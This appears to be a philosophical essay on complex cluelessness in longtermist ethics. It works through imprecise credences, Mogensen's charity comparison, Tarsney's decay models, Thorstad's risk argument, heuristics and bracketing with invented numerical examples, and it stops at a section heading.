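# Responses to complex cluelessness in longtermist decisions

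## What complex cluelessness is and why it blocks a decision

A person faces complex cluelessness when they have serious reasons to think that an act would improve the far future, serious reasons to think that the same act would worsen it, and no principled way to weigh these reasons against each other. This is a particular problem for longtermism, the view that, in most important choices, what we ought to do depends mainly on possible effects on the far future. If those effects settle what we ought to do, and we cannot tell whether an act would make the far future better or worse, then thinking about consequences seems to give no guidance.

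### Simple and complex cluelessness

Ignorance about the future does not always block a decision. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays or speeds up other people, some of whom conceive a child that day. A difference of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child goes on to do is among the consequences of the good deed. These effects do not fade with time or actually cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which the expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps.

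The unforeseeable effects do cancel in expectation, and Greaves argues that this is enough. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exactly parallel story in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal credence (degree of belief), so they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on, which makes this a case of simple cluelessness. The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, by which equal evidence calls for equal credence. An unrestricted version of that principle leads to contradictions, because the same possibilities can be divided up in many ways. Greaves thinks that some restricted version must nonetheless be right, since medical statistics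 could hardly do without one. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

In complex cases the parallel stories are missing. Greaves gives three conditions for a choice between two acts, A and B:

- we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B;
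- we have some reasons to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because of the child deaths it averts. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through parents' decisions about how many children to have, and the total effect on other people may well be larger than the benefit to the children themselves. It is unclear whether a larger population is good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are asymmetric because they draw on different evidence and values, and no plausible principle justifies a credence of one half merely because both sides are inconclusive.

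### Imprecise credences and the maximality rule

On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has a precise credence in every relevant proposition, so she settles on these credences somehow and maximises expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the right answer. But any particular credence looks arbitrary when the evidence favours it no more than nearby values.

Greaves explores an alternative, imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The set is called the representor, and each function in it is one admissible way of reading the evidence. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise Bayesianism, treats this kind of indeterminacy as suspended judgment, which differs from merely distrusting exact numbers or expecting to revise them.

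With many probability functions an act no longer has one expected value, so the instruction to maximise expected value needs a replacement. The maximality rule is the one that matters most here. It makes an act permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every probability function in the representor. (Greaves calls it the liberal criterion.)

A small example makes the consequences easy to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it estimates nothing about any real charity. A donor can give or not give. Giving yields a sure near-term benefit of 10, plus a long-run effect of +1000 with probability q or −1000 otherwise. Not giving yields 0. The expected value of giving is therefore

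10 + 1000q − 1000(1 − q) = 2000q − 990.

Suppose that the evidence allows any value of q from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Act | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | −190 | 10 | 210 |
| Give, with 20 added to the near-term benefit | −170 | 30 | 230 |
| Do not give | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving is better on some functions and worse on others, so maximality permits both acts. Adding 20 to the near-term benefit triples it, but the range then runs from −170 to +230, so both acts remain permissible. This also shows that the two original acts are not equally good, because if they were, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Maximality would require the donor to give only if the near-term benefit exceeded 200, twenty times its original size.

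In the table, the ranges for the plain and improved donations overlap almost entirely, but the improved donation is better by 20 at every value of q, so the plain one is impermissible when both are available. Maximality compares acts under each probability function separately, so overlapping ranges alone do not determine whether an act is permissible.

Greaves is not sure that the rule captures what is troubling about cluelessness. If both acts are permissible, the donor should be no more troubled than someone choosing between two equally good bales of hay, but many donors are. Greaves also points out that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children meets her three conditions just as well, and most people live with the arbitrariness in those choices. The unease about charity may therefore have another source.

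### Mogensen's argument

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applied this machinery to the rankings of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a US charity that grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put the cost of an outcome as good as averting a young child's death through bednets at between $757 and $3,197. On near-term benefits the comparison is not close. The argument that an impartially benevolent donor still need not prefer the bednets has three premises:

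1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from possible long-run effects.
2. Our evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational donor's representor contains at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does better.
3. The maximality rule governs choices of this kind.

It follows that the donor may give to either charity.

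The size of the possible future supports the claim that long-run effects dominate. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value of at least a hundred million lives. Fewer malaria deaths would presumably alter population, technology and the environment, and so shift that risk slightly up or down. Even a tiny shift would far outweigh the lives that the nets save.

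The premise about evidence is harder to establish. Mogensen reviews studies that disagree about whether averting child deaths ultimately raises or lowers population. Even a clear answer would leave open whether growth is good, since larger populations strain the natural world but also seem to produce more innovation. This makes wide credences plausible, but no accepted theory determines how far a given body of evidence should spread a representor. Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove the spread is wide enough, and appeals instead to an intuition he considers forceful and common. In the donation example, the donor is stuck only because some admissible value of q lies below 0.495. If the evidence confined q to values between 0.5 and 0.6, giving would be worth between 10 and 210, and maximality would require it.

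Mogensen defends maximality as no worse overall than its competitors, though it has an awkward result in a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone will offer you two bets in quick succession: one wins $15 if a proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but with suitably imprecise credences maximality lets you decline each in turn. A more cautious rule, which ranks acts by their lowest expected value in the representor, avoids that result but treats the worst estimate as if it were correct. In the donation example it would forbid giving, because −190 is less than 0. A stricter rule permits an act only if it comes out best on at least one probability function in the representor. This rule agrees with maximality when there are two options, but with more it can rule out Make-A-Wish, because for each way bednets might do harm,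 some other project, such as family planning, may tackle that harm and do better than granting wishes. Mogensen doubts that we can identify such projects with confidence.

He expects the same conclusion to hold for GiveWell's other top charities, and he doubts that work aimed directly at the far future avoids it, since nobody can observe its results over the relevant timescales. He is still inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist rankings are correct, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them, takes the long run seriously and does not play down our uncertainty.

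### Unawareness

The discussion so far assumes that the donor knows the possible outcomes. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that this assumes too much, because Mogensen leaves out crucial considerations that nobody has discovered yet. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a summary of a longer series of essays, bases an argument on this problem, which it calls unawareness. Unawareness is the failure to conceive of some outcomes, states or options that bear on the decision. DiGiovanni also uses the word for outcomes that we conceive of too coarsely to evaluate, such as "humanity settles other planets", which covers futures of very different value.

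His normative premise is that we are justified in preferring A to B on impartial altruistic grounds only if we in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that if our grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. The empirical premise is that our grasp is that coarse for any pair of acts. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on these grounds. This conclusion is much broader than Mogensen's, which is about charities, but it still allows other reasons for preferring an act, such as honesty and compassion.

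One reply is that unknown consequences cancel, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration should change our beliefs about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does. DiGiovanni responds that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off. In the donation example, unawareness would widen the range of q and also make the figures +1000 and −1000 indefinite.

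The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise. DiGiovanni accepts that people are also unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, but holds that longtermist decisions differ in degree, because in local matters we understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success. It is a matter of judgment whether this difference is large enough to rule out *every* comparison, and he admits that the intuitions behind that judgment are hard to spell out.

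### Third options and coin tosses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection to the argument in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, an August 2026 entry for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. In Thornley's example, you are so clueless about a proposition X that your representor includes probabilities for X below 0.01 and above 0.99. You can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for sure. Neither bet beats the sure life on every probability function in your representor. But the sure life isn't the best option on any of them, because whenever one bet saves fewer than one life in expectation, the other saves more than 99. Choosing the single life seems wrong. If it is wrong, and only consequences are at stake, you must be justified in preferring at least one of the bets to it, which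 the normative premise denies.

A defender of the premise could reject that intuition, so Thornley adds a coin toss. The agent bets on X if the coin lands heads and against X if it lands tails. The expected number of lives saved is now 50 on every function, so the coin toss beats saving one life for sure under the maximality rule itself. More generally, under standard assumptions, an act that is best on no function in the representor is worse on every function than some mixed action (a lottery over the available acts). Finding one real act that ideal reflection could never rank first would therefore be enough to refute DiGiovanni's conclusion.

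A coin toss also works in the donation example if we add a second charity with the opposite long-run effect. This charity produces a sure 10, then −1000 with probability q or +1000 otherwise. Tossing a coin to choose between the two charities has an expected value of 10 whatever q is, which is better than not giving. Without the second charity, a coin toss doesn't help, because giving is best when q is above 0.495 and not giving is best when q is below it.

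Real acts that fail the test are harder to find than Thornley first thought. He proposed a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish as an example, arguing that reflection could hardly favour exactly $5 over both $4.99 and $5.01. In the comments he conceded that this argument does not work, because an act that ties with its neighbours may still be among the best. He still thinks the donation fails the test, but showing this requires comparing it with everything else the donor could do.

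Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced in *Results* that Thornley had won first prize and that the three judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had not significantly changed their minds. Clifton said that coming out best on one function is very thin support for an act that may look terrible on another. He also doubted that anyone must prefer the coin toss, since that preference disappears as soon as the coin lands.

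In the comments, DiGiovanni wrote that he did not "yet buy" the argument. He allowed that he would probably not be clueless in Thornley's artificial case about people trapped in a box, but could think of no real case like it. In September 2026 he clarified that "expect" covers any rough weighing of what the idealised self might conclude, and that his claim concerns the balance of our reasons, since we may well have some reasons on each side. This makes the normative premise less demanding but does not answer the coin-toss argument, which assumes that premise. Thornley's argument seems to show that imprecise credences allow some preferences in principle, but his rule, which permits any act that is uniquely best on some function, still permits either giving or not giving in the original donation example.

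The main proposals for escaping this result each change a different assumption behind it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney changes the estimate of long-run effects by using models in which an act's influence fades over time. Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad change the way of deciding. They defend heuristics, which are simple decision rules that deliberately ignore some of the available information. Bracketing changes which effects count by setting aside those about which the donor is clueless. Robust satisficing replaces the decision rule with one that favours the option that is good enough across the widest range of plausible futures or probability functions.

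## Modelling how long-run effects fade: Tarsney's expected-value response

If an act's influence on the distant future fades quickly enough, the donor can ignore the possibilities that left her stuck and decide on near-term effects alone. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) examines whether it does. The stakes grow the further ahead we look, because civilisation could last for hundreds of millions of years and settle other stars. But our ability to predictably influence events declines with time, and it may decline faster than the stakes grow. If so, longtermism is false even if we care about future people as much as present ones.

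Some evidence supports this pessimism. Expert forecasts in politics and economics are often little better than chance, and they get worse the further ahead they look. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody has measured how quickly influence declines over the periods that matter. He therefore treats the rate of decline as a variable and works out how low it must be for a longtermist project to beat an ordinary one.

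Tarsney assumes that a rational agent assigns precise probabilities to the relevant possibilities, values outcomes by the total welfare they contain, and maximises expected value. He deliberately chooses assumptions that favour longtermism, so that if it still fails, the reason is the facts about persistence. For the empirical figures, however, he mostly picks values that are less favourable to longtermism.

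### Two ways to spend $1 million

Tarsney imagines a philanthropic organisation with $1 million to grant, which it could spend on global health. GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the grant would save about 333 lives. If each life saved adds 30 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), the grant yields 10,000 of these years, which Tarsney defines as one unit of value.

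Alternatively, the organisation could try to reduce existential risk, for instance by funding research on pandemics from new pathogens. Tarsney assumes that this grant has no near-term benefit. It only raises, by p, the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years, when his far future begins.

To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity works only on survival for the next thousand years, and takes one percentage point as a safe lower bound on how much this would raise the chance of survival. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would supply 10^16 hours in that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or 2×10^-12 of the total, and one per cent of that gives p = 2×10^-14. Other published estimates of what such spending achieves imply higher values of p, in one case 10^-7.

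The effect of the grant lasts until the first exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. Such an event can be negative, destroying the civilisation that the grant helped to save, or positive, such as the evolution of another intelligent species whose civilisation would have replaced ours if we had gone extinct. "Exogenous" means only that the choice of grant doesn't affect the event's probability, so a self-destructive war counts. If these events occur at a constant average rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt).

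### The steady state model

In the simpler model, humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value v every year:

EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = 500 million years.

The integral's upper limit is roughly the earliest date at which the Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion quality-adjusted life years a year, which is 6×10^5 units. Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, the average wait for the first nullifying event. The expected value is therefore about pv/r.

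Since p × v = 2×10^-14 × 6×10^5 = 1.2×10^-8, the existential-risk grant is worth more than 1 unit only if r is below about 1.2×10^-8 a year, or one nullifying event every 80 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, because the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone exceed that rate.

But the threshold is proportional to both p and v, which are rough guesses. With p = 10^-10 and a civilisation that produces a hundred times as much value each year, p × v = 10^-10 × 6×10^7 = 0.006. The grant then has the higher expected value even if a nullifying event occurs about once every 170 years.

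### The cubic growth model

The second model adds value from settling space:

EV = p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt.

Here n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t, and w is the value each star produces per year. Tarsney assumes that settlement spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the settled volume grows with the cube of time. He sets w at 3×10^4 units, which corresponds to 300 million people around an average star.

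While expansion stays within the Milky Way, w × n(t) is about 0.0028 × t³. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so after multiplying by p, the settlement term equals roughly 3.3×10^-16/r⁴ units. The term reaches 1 unit at r ≈ 1.35×10^-4, or about one nullifying event every 7,400 years. A tenfold fall in r multiplies the term by ten thousand, but only while the settlers remain within the galaxy. They pass its edge after 1.3 million years, and stars are scarcer beyond it.

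| Nullifying events per year (r) | Steady state: value of the existential-risk grant | Cubic growth: value of the same grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10^-4 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10^-5 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10^-6 | 0.012 | 47 million |

(The health grant is worth 1 throughout.)

Tarsney thinks that 1.35×10^-4 is towards the high end of plausible long-run rates, but he is reasonably confident only that r is below 10^-2, so his first result is mixed. Exponential decay eventually outpaces cubic growth, so the value accumulates within a limited period. At r = 10^-5, 99% of it arrives in the first million years. He suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. The rate is probably higher for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo such reforms or achieve them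 without our help.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique of an earlier draft, objected that Tarsney starts the decay only after a thousand years and so assumes the persistence that a sceptic doubts. The objection is partly unfair, because p is defined as the change in the probability of surviving to that date, so any earlier fading should already have lowered it. But Tarsney gets p by dividing up a guess about what all of humanity could achieve, and a sceptic has little reason to accept that guess.

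### Uncertainty about r, and Thorstad's high-risk argument

So far each calculation uses a single value of r. An expected-value maximiser should average over the values that r might take, which changes the result greatly. Suppose we give space settlement a probability of only one in a thousand and, if it happens, give r ≤ 10^-6 another one in a thousand. At r = 10^-6 the grant is worth about 47 million units, so this one-in-a-million scenario alone adds about 47 units to its expected value, and the health grant's expected value is far lower.

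Tarsney also considers a future in which computers built around stars run 10^25 happy simulated lives per star. If we give this future a further one-in-a-million probability, the total rises above 10^11 units. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability might be as small as 10^-1000. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits that the choice is partly subjective.

The calculation leaves out bad futures of the same size. Tarsney assumes in a footnote that the average value of a settled star is not negative across the cases short of the simulated paradise. Friedman and colleagues point out that settlers might take factory farming with them or run simulations full of suffering, and that a tiny probability of the worst cases could make the average negative. They doubt that this overturns his conclusion, but it shows that uncertainty can lower the expected value as well as raise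 it.

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) bears directly on r. Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe it is very high, and Thorstad argues that this belief undermines the case for reducing it. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f times the value of one century, however high the risk is, because survivors face the same danger in the next century. If later centuries are more valuable, the reduction is worth less when risk is higher. If the value of each century grows cubically, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 73,500 times the value of the present century at a constant risk of 2% per century, but only 60 times at 20%.

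In Tarsney's models this is a large r. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.0022 per year, and if it continued through the far future, the existential-risk grant would be worth about 0.00002 units even with space settlement. People who believe risk is high can avoid this result by supposing that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calculates that if risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. He examines three reasons to expect a quick drop (growing wisdom, richer societies spending more on safety, and settlement of other planets) and finds them all weak. For example, space colonies would protect us from asteroids, but he doubts that they would soon offer much protection against engineered pandemics.

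The usual reply is that weak support is enough. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's argument succeeds only if the probability of getting risk close to zero is close to zero. On Tarsney's figures, at r = 10^-6 with space settlement, a credence of about one in 47 million makes the existential-risk grant equal to the health grant. It is hard to be that sure that risk will stay high forever, so I doubt that Thorstad's argument can defeat longtermism for someone who accepts all three of Tarsney's assumptions. But it does make the case for longtermism depend on scenarios that, on Thorstad's view of the evidence, we have little reason to expect.

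### How small a probability should count

This dependence raises the worry about fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. The 47 units above come from a chance of about 2×10^-20 that both the favourable scenario is true and the grant makes the difference between survival and extinction.

Tarsney proposes a measure of how far a choice depends on such chances. It ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then removes the worst outcomes up to a total probability of µ and the best outcomes up to the same probability. The smallest µ that changes which option has the highest expected value is µ*, and the score is 1 − 2µ*. A score close to 1 means that removing a small probability from each end would reverse the decision.

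Tarsney thinks µ* could be 10^-18 or less on pessimistic assumptions. It could be 10^-8 or more if p is around 10^-7 and the favourable scenarios are all more likely than not. The resulting scores are both nearly indistinguishable from 1, so the measure is more useful for comparing choices than for deciding which are unacceptable. It also gives a high score to any near tie, even between two ordinary options. Tarsney sets no cutoff, but he regards the choice between the two grants as borderline on the theory he prefers, which sometimes permits people to ignore small probabilities.

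It is hard to accept fanaticism only up to a point. Friedman and colleagues raise Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims supernatural powers and promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your money. If tiny probabilities always count in full, the stranger can promise more value than all the settled galaxies could contain, and the calculations about r become irrelevant. Anyone who is persuaded by the prospect of settling galaxies but not by the stranger must therefore be setting a limit on fanaticism, and needs to explain where it lies.

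### When the sign of p is in doubt

Tarsney's models address the worry that our influence on the far future is too weak. Complex cluelessness is about the direction of that influence, which Tarsney takes as given. He notes that p can be negative because it is a difference between two probabilities, but adds that an agent would only consider the grant if she judged p to be positive, which the clueless donor cannot do.

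Work on existential risk could plausibly backfire. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions technology for deflecting asteroids, which some leading researchers on existential risk oppose because people could also use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. The health grant's effect on extinction risk matters too, since p is the difference between the chances of survival under the two grants. If saving children's lives changes population and technology, as Mogensen argued about bednets, and those changes shift extinction risk by just 10^-13, the shift would be five times Tarsney's p.

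Suppose, then, that the evidence allows any p from −10^-14 to 2×10^-14, a range invented for illustration. The result is proportional to p, so in the cubic model with r = 10^-6 the existential-risk grant is worth anything from about −24 million to +47 million units. The health grant's one unit falls within that range, so the maximality rule permits either grant. A lower r widens the range in both directions. At r = 10^-3, however, the whole range lies within 0.001 of zero, so maximality requires the health grant.

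Fast fading can therefore remove cluelessness, but it does so by making longtermism false. In the donation example, if fading shrinks the long-run effect from ±1000 to ±X and leaves the sure benefit of 10 unchanged, the lowest expected value of giving (at q = 0.4) is 10 − 0.2X. This is positive only when X is below 50, so the effect has to shrink by a factor of more than 20. But if the donor gives even a 5% probability to the effect lasting undiminished, its expected size is at least 50, and she is clueless again. Uncertainty about r supports longtermism against the charge of weak influence, but it also keeps the donor clueless.

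Tarsney does not claim to have solved this problem. He leaves open how longtermism fares with imprecise credences, with unawareness, or with agents who have limited capacity to reason about the future, and suspects that it may fare worse there. He also raises the worry about v that civilisation might survive but drift between good and bad conditions, so that the expected value of its survival is close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and bad possibilities would have to balance almost exactly. That reply works for a single probability function. But with a set of them, the expected value of survival could be hugely positive on some and hugely negative on others, which would leave the donor clueless without any such balance.

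### Acting on a best guess

A simpler response keeps the precise probabilities but drops the models. In *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, Broome holds that the axioms of expected utility theory apply even when there are no objective probabilities. On this view, we should estimate the probabilities as well as we can and choose accordingly.

Michael Dickens defended this approach against DiGiovanni in *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess*, an August 2026 entry for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. He thinks we should act as if we had precise credences, even when we never write them down. He argues that unawareness affects every decision, including whether to eat a sandwich, and that it doesn't stop us from eating. Geopolitical forecasters make useful predictions without a complete list of possible outcomes, and Dickens sees predicting the far future as a harder case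 of the same task. He also thinks people can have good reasons they can't state, as mathematicians do when they correctly sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it.

In the donation example, this advice always gives an answer. The donor should give if her best guess for q is above 0.495 and keep her money if it is below. Giving is worth +10 at q = 0.50 and −10 at q = 0.49. She cannot distinguish between these two values on her evidence, yet they lead to opposite decisions. Dickens accepts that his credences may shift as he thinks further, and is content to act on whichever one he holds when he stops. If the donor does the same and her guess moves between 0.4 and 0.6 as she thinks, her decision depends on when she stops.

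The sandwich is different because the guess hardly matters. If the long-run effect of giving were only ±10, giving would be worth 20q, which is positive for any q above zero, so a careless estimate would do no harm. Dickens is right that there is no sharp boundary between such cases and the far future, and some geopolitical forecasts are also sensitive to small changes in judgment. But forecasters can check their guesses against events and improve, while the donor will never find out whether 0.49 was a better estimate than 0.50. This leaves room for the objection that a choice should hold up across many reasonable estimates.

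Best guesses are also hard to form when the uncertainty is about values. In the bednet case, we are partly uncertain about whether a larger population is good. Broome (2012), in *Climate Matters*, warns that expected value theory can rarely help with such uncertainty, because most theories of value do not share a unit, and averaging them is like averaging a distance and a speed. A donor who settles on q = 0.5 would have to do something similar, since her figure combines a population forecast with a judgment about whether growth is good.

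## Setting long-run effects aside: simple decision rules and bracketing

A donor who has no usable estimate of her decision's long-run effects could leave them out. Most people already do this when they choose what to buy or when to go to bed. But it is hard to justify if long-run effects make up nearly all of what is at stake. One defence is that simple rules are a sensible way to make everyday decisions. A more radical defence is that effects we are clueless about give us no reason to choose either option.

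### Getting up early or sleeping in

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from a longtermist premise: in most cases, nearly all of an option's expected value comes from its effects on the long-term future. They apply it to the choice between getting up early and sleeping in. Getting up early might make you more productive, and there is a tiny chance that the extra work leads to a book that people study for as long as they have studied Plato's *Republic*. Possibilities like this outweigh the ordinary effects of getting up, and you cannot tell which option they favour overall. Two problems follow:

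- **Decision paralysis:** in typical choices, it is unclear whether a rational person can be justified in acting at all, and if so, how she should act.
- **Decision-making demandingness:** in typical choices, a person must spend a great deal of time and effort to choose rationally, because she has to consider a huge number of future contingencies.

Some paralysis and effort may be appropriate when a foundation plans its spending, but not when someone sets an alarm clock.

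Thorstad and Mogensen reject several solutions. Gathering more evidence takes even more effort and itself has unknown long-run effects. Using precise probabilities makes the choice depend, as with the donor's best guess, on differences that nobody can detect, such as that between a 10^-16 and a 10^-14 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Treating tiny probabilities as zero doesn't help, because nobody knows where the cutoff lies or whether these chances fall below it. The long-run effects also don't cancel out as they do in simple cluelessness, because we have some reason to think that early risers get more done and that this affects the future.

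The remaining solution is to use imprecise credences, and the objection to it concerns the available decision rules. When credences are as wide as cluelessness requires, some rules permit almost anything, including spending the day poisoning pigeons instead of going to work. Others permit nothing or give no verdict, and rules that consider only the best and worst expected values ignore everything in between.

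### How to decide when we don't know what is best

Thorstad and Mogensen then describe three cases where they think it is fairly clear how a person should decide. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-run effects of longtermist projects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide or, failing that, compare a few options using rough models. Someone lying in bed should gather no evidence and choose quickly based on a few short-term effects. Any solution has to explain why long-run effects should play a smaller part in the decision as the stakes fall.

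Their explanation depends on the difference between substantive rationality, which concerns the option we choose, and procedural rationality, which concerns how we choose it. A choice can be rational in one sense but not the other. If Frank buys the best available shares because mysterious voices told him to, he has chosen the rational option in an irrational way. It can also be rational to adopt an irrational way of deciding. If a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe, you might do best to make yourself temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on you. We may therefore know how to decide without knowing which option is best.

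Often the right procedure is a heuristic. To predict the winner of a tennis match with the recognition heuristic, you check whether you have heard of exactly one of the players. If you have, you predict that this player will win and ignore everything else you know about the match. People who do this predict quite well.

A simple rule saves effort, but it can also be more accurate than a complex one. For a statistical model,

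expected predictive error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Irreducible error comes from noise in the data. Bias is the model's tendency to predict systematically too high or too low, and variance is how much its predictions change when we fit it to a different sample. Suppose your model predicts how many miles a car will last from its make and design. Adding the driver's weight hardly reduces the bias, but it lets the model fit more coincidences in the data, so variance rises and predictions about new cars tend to get worse.

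This gives two classes of features that can make it rational to ignore the long run:

- **The balance of effort and accuracy:** how much deliberation costs, how predictable the long-run effects are, and how much is at stake.
- **The errors that complexity brings:** how many variables and untested assumptions a long-run model needs, how biased its estimated inputs are, and whether anyone can test it against observations.

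Both classes favour a quick decision about when to get up. More thought would take a lot of effort compared with what it could achieve, and nobody has observed the long-run effects of early rising. This removes the demandingness problem, and Thorstad and Mogensen think it largely removes paralysis.

However, the defence covers only ordinary decisions, not the choice of a long-term policy. It is also little help to the donor in our example, because a rough model of her donation would still be consistent with any q from 0.4 to 0.6, so she could not use it to decide whether to give.

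### The missing track record

People have tested heuristics on tasks whose results they can check, such as predicting tennis matches. DiGiovanni objects to appeals to heuristics because a strategy that copes well with unknown factors at local scales may not do so at the scale of the far future. *The Learning Trap*, a 2026 response to his essays, explains that he makes the same objection to the practical case for precise best guesses, which is based on markets and repeated bets.

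Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) accept much the same point in *Tough enough?*, a later paper on long-term policy. They argue that we have very little evidence about how *any* kind of decision procedure performs over the long run. If we did, we would know roughly what works and would be less uncertain.

A defender of heuristics can reply that elaborate long-run models have no track record either, and take more work. If you can't tell whether such a model would improve your choice, that seems to be a good reason not to build one. But it doesn't explain why you should then decide by short-term effects instead of tossing a coin, which takes even less work. The argument from bias and variance would justify using short-term effects if the effects we leave out did not systematically favour one option, but we cannot assume that in cases of complex cluelessness.

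Using a decision procedure also has long-run effects of its own, which threatens a regress. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses the general form of this problem, in which each decision about how to decide raises a further one. Thorstad and Mogensen can resist the regress because they deny that a procedure is rational only when choosing to use it is the best act. But they still need to explain why short-term effects should be decisive.

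### Bracketing

Bracketing offers such an account. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) starts from the intuition that the children whom bednets would protect give us a reason to donate, and that our cluelessness about the effects on everyone else does not override this reason. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop this into a formal theory in a paper with the same title. The theory uses imprecise credences, despite Thorstad and Mogensen's objections, because a set of probability functions may describe our beliefs correctly even if we dislike the decision rules built on it.

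To compare two acts by bracketing:

1. Divide the consequences among "locations of value", such as individual people or regions of space and time.
2. Find every set of locations for which the probability functions in the representor do not disagree about which act produces more total value.
3. Keep only the maximal sets, which are those that we cannot enlarge without creating disagreement.
4. Prefer an act if at least one maximal set favours it and none favours the alternative.

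In the donation example, giving is better by 10 for the near-term beneficiaries. For future generations, the difference ranges from −200 to +200. If we count both groups, it ranges from −190 to +210, so giving is better on some functions and worse on others. The near-term beneficiaries are therefore the only maximal set, and under bracketing the donor should give, whereas the maximality rule only permits her to.

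Clifton stresses that bracketing is not a heuristic for maximising expected value. It changes which effects count, and even a donor with unlimited time to think should bracket if her evidence left her clueless. The lack of a track record is therefore no objection, because bracketing is a standard for what we should choose, not a method for predicting which act will turn out best.

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term causes in general. In Tarsney's example of two grants, if the existential-risk grant might either lower or raise the chance of survival, bracketing sets the far future aside and favours the health grant. A longtermist who is confident that the existential-risk grant helps would avoid this result, since bracketing agrees with expected value whenever all the functions agree with each other. But they argue that such confidence is rarely justified. Cutting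 nuclear arsenals, for example, could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

An objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden applies to bracketing's central idea. If neither of two acts is better for one person, but they are not equally good for that person either, there is no tie for someone else's benefit to break. In the donation example, for instance, adding 20 to the near-term benefit did not settle which act has the higher expected value. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a way of weighing reasons that they reject. They argue for bracketing on the grounds that it fits our intuitions about cases like the bednets.

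Those intuitions are weaker when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose that q could be anything from 0.3 to 0.49. The total effect of giving would then lie between −390 and −10, and bracketing would forbid it. If the range extended to 0.501, the effect on future generations would lie between −400 and +2. The donor would then be clueless about that effect, and bracketing would *require* her to give, even though giving does more harm than good across almost the whole range. Precise credences make decisions depend on arbitrary differences in probability, and bracketing here makes them depend on arbitrary differences in where the representor ends.

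### Conflicting sets and locations of value

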